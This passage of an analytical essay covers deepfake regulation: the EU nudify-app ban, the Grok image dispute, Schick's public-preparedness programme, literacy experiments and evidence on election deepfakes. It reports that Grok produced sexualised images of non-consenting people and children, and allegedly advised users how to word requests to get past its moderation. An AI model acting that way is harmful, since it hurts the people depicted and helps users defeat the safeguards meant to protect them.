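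Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the cap for small and medium-sized companies is whichever figure is lower. A nudify company with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €70,000, so losing the European market may deter such companies more. The digital rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

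On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that removing content afterwards, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough".

### The dispute over Grok

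Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, built the chatbot Grok into the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated and posted millions of sexualised images between December 2025 and January 2026, including more than 20,000 depicting children, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). Reuters found in February 2026 that Grok still made sexualised images after new restrictions, even when users warned it that the people in them did not consent.

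This should have been an easier case than the Telegram bot because the developer was known and the app was in the main stores. Yet Sherman reports that Apple and Google still carried Grok in December. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its investigation in October, nine months after opening it (Ofcom, 2026).

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue. They rely on consumer-protection law and allege that SpaceX misled people about Grok's safety while promoting a "spicy mode". Virginia's investigators say Grok even advised users which words to avoid to get past its moderation. X replied that the users responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards, and SpaceX is suing at least two people for alleged misuse. If Virginia can prove that Grok gave this advice, it will be hard to blame only the users.

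The EU standard looks well suited to such a case, but it came into force too late for the images of last winter. It would also miss some of them, because it covers only exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, and many sexualised pictures show neither. Minnesota's anti-nudify law, by contrast, counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even if the person consented, which Techdirt's Mike Masnick considers too broad to be constitutional. A judge ruled against Musk's challenge in September, but Masnick criticises the ruling for relying on a delay of almost three months in bringing the case.

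In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato is suing SpaceX over sexualised images that Grok users made of her. The company argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's privacy. If a court accepts this argument, a clear AI label could help the company's defence without helping the person pictured.

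## Preparing the public and dividing the work between governments and industry

Laws against deepfakes need an offender, and they do little for a public that no longer knows what to believe. The closing programme of Schick's 2020 book is aimed at that wider problem. The Irish Times reviewer Brian Maye, whom the bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes, summed it up as a call to "understand, defend and fight back". Reaction's *The era of infocalypse* describes the steps in more detail:

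- To understand, people should learn what hostile states do with disinformation and how convincing it can be.
- To defend themselves, they should answer falsehoods with accurate information, adopt technical tools that help, and pass adequate regulation of AI.
- To fight back, media companies and social networks should work together to expose disinformation campaigns.

Individuals can take only the first step and part of the second, though the review presents all of them as things individuals can do. A reader can't pass an AI law or make Facebook share information with Twitter.

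Schick's *Deepfakes* gives ordinary readers modest advice. According to a summary by the book-digest service Blinkist, copied into a Goodreads review, they should support credible journalism and use fact-checkers such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States or Full Fact in Britain. They should also visit a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, to see how good the fakes are. Another Goodreads reviewer complained that the book "offers very little on what to do".

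Schick's example of fighting back is more substantial. CNN, Facebook, Twitter and Graphika, a company that maps online networks, together exposed Operation Double Deceit, a Russian-backed disinformation operation in Ghana. Exposing such an operation means finding out who runs the accounts, which works whether or not AI made the posts. It also needs the platforms' help, which a programme based on voluntary cooperation cannot compel, and platforms have become less willing to give it. The International Fact-Checking Network writes that platforms used to act against fraud when bad publicity forced them to, and that this changed sharply after Donald Trump's election. Trump and his allies call fact-checking censorship, and Meta has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

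### Individual skill and shared institutions

Media literacy is a personal skill, such as checking who published a story before believing it. Societal resilience is a society's ability to correct a falsehood even when most people lack the time or skill to check it themselves. It depends on newspapers, fact-checkers, public bodies and some agreement about what counts as evidence.

In an Information Security Forum podcast recorded in 2023 and released in March 2024, Schick said that education and literacy were "the harder thing" compared with technical solutions. She wanted people to understand what AI can do in their own line of work, which is more practical than general advice to be sceptical. For example, a payments clerk who knows that software can clone the boss's voice can call the boss back to check before sending money.

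Experiments suggest that general literacy training works, though it can also lower belief in mainstream news. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) showed some participants Facebook's tips for spotting false news and then asked everyone to rate headlines. In the United States, the share who considered a false headline accurate fell from 32% to 24%. Belief in mainstream headlines fell by less, so the gap between the ratings of mainstream and false news widened by 26.5%. Some of the improvement remained weeks later. In India, the gap widened by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample, but the tips had no effect in a largely rural area.

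*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested for the side effect directly, in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation all made people less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones.

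How much this matters depends on how many of the stories people normally see are false. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 stories in someone's feed are false, and that training leads this person to reject an extra 8% of the false stories and an extra 2% of the true ones. Their discernment, the usual measure of judgment, has improved, but they now reject four more false stories and 19 more true ones. Training that improves discernment can therefore leave people believing less of what is true, although believing a false story may do far more harm than rejecting a true one.

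This is a problem for Schick, who considers disbelief in real evidence the greater danger. Her first step is to teach people how convincing fakes have become, and a politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as fake relies on the audience knowing that. Teaching it is safer if people also have a way to find out whether a recording is real. However, neither experiment tested deepfakes, and reading a headline is a different task from watching a video.

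Estonia is the book's example of resilience. One Goodreads reviewer reports that Schick credits the country's success against Russian disinformation to its technology and to "psychological defenses", meaning a sense of community and shared values. The reviewer doubts that the United States could develop these soon.

A later case illustrates the institutional part. In summer 2024, a day after Kaja Kallas's nomination as the EU's foreign policy chief was announced, Russian outlets began using an old family photograph to make false claims about her background. Investigative journalists at Delfi, an Estonian news outlet, and local fact-checkers quickly debunked the story (New Eastern Europe, 2025), so most Estonians did not have to investigate the photograph themselves.

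In NORDIS's *Seeking truth, ensuring quality* (2025), a Nordic collection on journalism and disinformation, Paula Gori of the European Digital Media Observatory argues that preparedness depends on stable, well-funded infrastructure. Such infrastructure would be a natural addition to Schick's programme. According to a review by Digitalis, her book already presents technology as amplifying human intentions and says that law and culture have not kept up with it.

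### Who should write the rules

Schick thinks governments cannot regulate AI without the companies that make it. "Regulators have to work with industry," she said on the Information Security Forum podcast. "There's no way they can do this themselves." She gave the example of provenance, where she saw industry leading the way and supporting regulators.

Her 2023 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, episode 326 of his show, helps explain why. According to Summify's *AI & Information Integrity*, an automated summary, they considered regulation necessary but hard to define because the technology was young and changing quickly, policymakers lacked the skills to understand it, and rules about content could conflict with free speech. A provenance rule avoids some of that conflict because no official has to decide whether a video is true. By 2025 Schick was speaking more generally. She said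 in the interview for Poughia that how to use AI in a "fair, safe, and ethical way" would be a dominant political issue, but named no rule that would achieve it.

California's demand for marks that are nearly impossible to remove is a good argument for consulting industry, because engineers could have told legislators that nobody can build them. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, likewise says in Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *AI could be a game changer for strengthening Europe's security* that regulators and industry must work closely together if the AI Act is to last.

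The danger is that companies will write rules that suit themselves. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argues in Chicago Booth's *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech?* that technology companies are gaining power at the expense of democratic institutions. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) objects that private firms are making decisions of constitutional importance behind closed doors. Both criticisms are about technology companies in general, but they also apply to provenance. The members of C2PA decide how a signed record works, and some also run the platforms that would have to keep and display it. Their standard can specify how to preserve a record, but it can't require a platform to do so.

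Schick's own forecast strengthens this objection. In the same podcast, she predicted that the technology giants would become "very, very, very powerful" and wondered whether they would monopolise the economic value of AI. Companies in that position would be unusually hard to negotiate with, especially for a regulator that relied on them for technical advice. Governments could reduce that dependence by hiring their own engineers or paying outside researchers to test industry proposals. For example, an independent analysis found that C2PA's specifications fell short of their own security goals.

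A workable compromise is for legislators to decide who has a duty and what happens if they ignore it, while companies help work out how to meet it. Europe's rules for marking AI content roughly follow this plan, combining binding duties in the AI Act with a voluntary code, described in eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* (2026). Companies can still gain a good deal by shaping the code, because it will influence what regulators accept as good enough, so it matters that outsiders can read it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute makes a similar complaint about the Trump administration's framework for reviewing security risks in AI models. Neither the framework nor the government's evaluations are public, so outsiders cannot judge the benchmarks that companies have to meet.

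### Europe, the United States and China

Schick has said much more about who will win the AI race than about what laws should govern AI. In the 2023 podcast, she expected the competition between the United States and China to continue and suspected that Europe "might fall behind a little bit". By January 2026, she doubted that Europe would be a contender at all.

Her newsletter moved in the same direction. Reletter's directory page *Industrial Intelligence* lists an issue, apparently from early 2025, with the message that the age of open capitalism is over and national security now comes first. A later issue is titled "AI Supremacy: Why Democracies Cannot Afford to Lose". The Saxton speakers' agency's advertisement for one of her talks describes China as "racing ahead with state-controlled AI, while the West debates regulation". The wording suggests impatience with regulation, but it is publicity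 for a speech and contains no policy proposal.

Schick seems to have made no clear public statement on the AI Act as a whole or on American AI law. Summify's list of things mentioned in the Harris episode includes the EU's legislation, but without any opinion of it. Her pessimism about Europe doesn't show whether she supports the Act, since someone can think that Europe builds too little and still want it to regulate deepfakes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, recommends strict rules alongside an aggressive industrial policy that supports European AI companies and infrastructure.

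The AI race also gives democracies little reason to avoid the rules Schick has suggested. China has marking rules too, and signing a file is cheap, according to Truepic. Labeling videos seems unlikely to affect who leads in AI, though rules that delay the release of powerful models plausibly could.

### Did election deepfakes justify the alarm?

Three years after Schick's book came out, the historian Daniel Immerwahr argued in The New Yorker that the fear of political deepfakes was misplaced. The blog post *How dangerous are deepfakes?* quotes his essay at length, including his conclusion that "The fakes aren't deep, and the deeps aren't fake." The misleading political videos circulating then were mostly cheapfakes, such as slowed-down footage that made Nancy Pelosi seem to slur her words. Realistic AI videos were mostly pornography or jokes, and Immerwahr compared their role to that of cartoons.

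He borrows his explanation from the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote. People rarely judge a picture only by looking at it. They ask where it came from, check with others and consider whether they would already have heard about such an event. Photographers have faked pictures since the nineteenth century without destroying public knowledge. Alexander Gardner, for instance, moved the body of a soldier killed in the American Civil War so that it could appear as two different men.

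In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database on the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI presenters to avoid reprisals from their government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar material without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor.

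Gavin Wilde, a former White House official who worked on election security, draws a similar lesson. He published the paper "Pyrite or Panic?" in 2025, and *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) discusses what did and didn't happen in the 2024 elections and how policy could focus less on technology. Schick's essay on cheapfakes shows that she is closer to these critics than her book's subtitle suggests.

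Such counts have limits. One reader of the blog post pointed out that researchers can only collect fakes that somebody has noticed. Another argued that a fake need not fool most people, because a few voters can decide a close election. Cost matters too, because even if a few hundred dollars is cheap for one video, making a thousand at that price, each aimed at a different town, is expensive.

A deepfake's timing could matter more than its realism. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly quickly denounced the video as fake and won easily. The case shows that someone will attempt the last-minute fake that Schick's readers worried about, but it is poor evidence that such a fake can change a result. It also fits Habgood-Coote's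 account, since voters had a candidate and a broadcaster who could correct the story. A local candidate in a town without a newspaper would have a harder time correcting a fake.

Some of the clearest political harm has been to women in politics. Nearly all the members of the European Parliament found in the 2026 search of abusive websites were women. Immerwahr had allowed that manipulated media can encourage the harassment of women even when it deceives nobody. Such harassment could keep people out of public life even if it changed no votes.

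Counting fakes can't measure whether liars succeed in dismissing real evidence, so that fear needs separate testing. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The lie won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective when they had seen a video. It did not reduce their general trust in the media. This is evidence that the liar's dividend exists for written reports rather than for the recordings that worry Schick most. The experiments predate the best current video generators, so people may now be more willing to doubt a recording.
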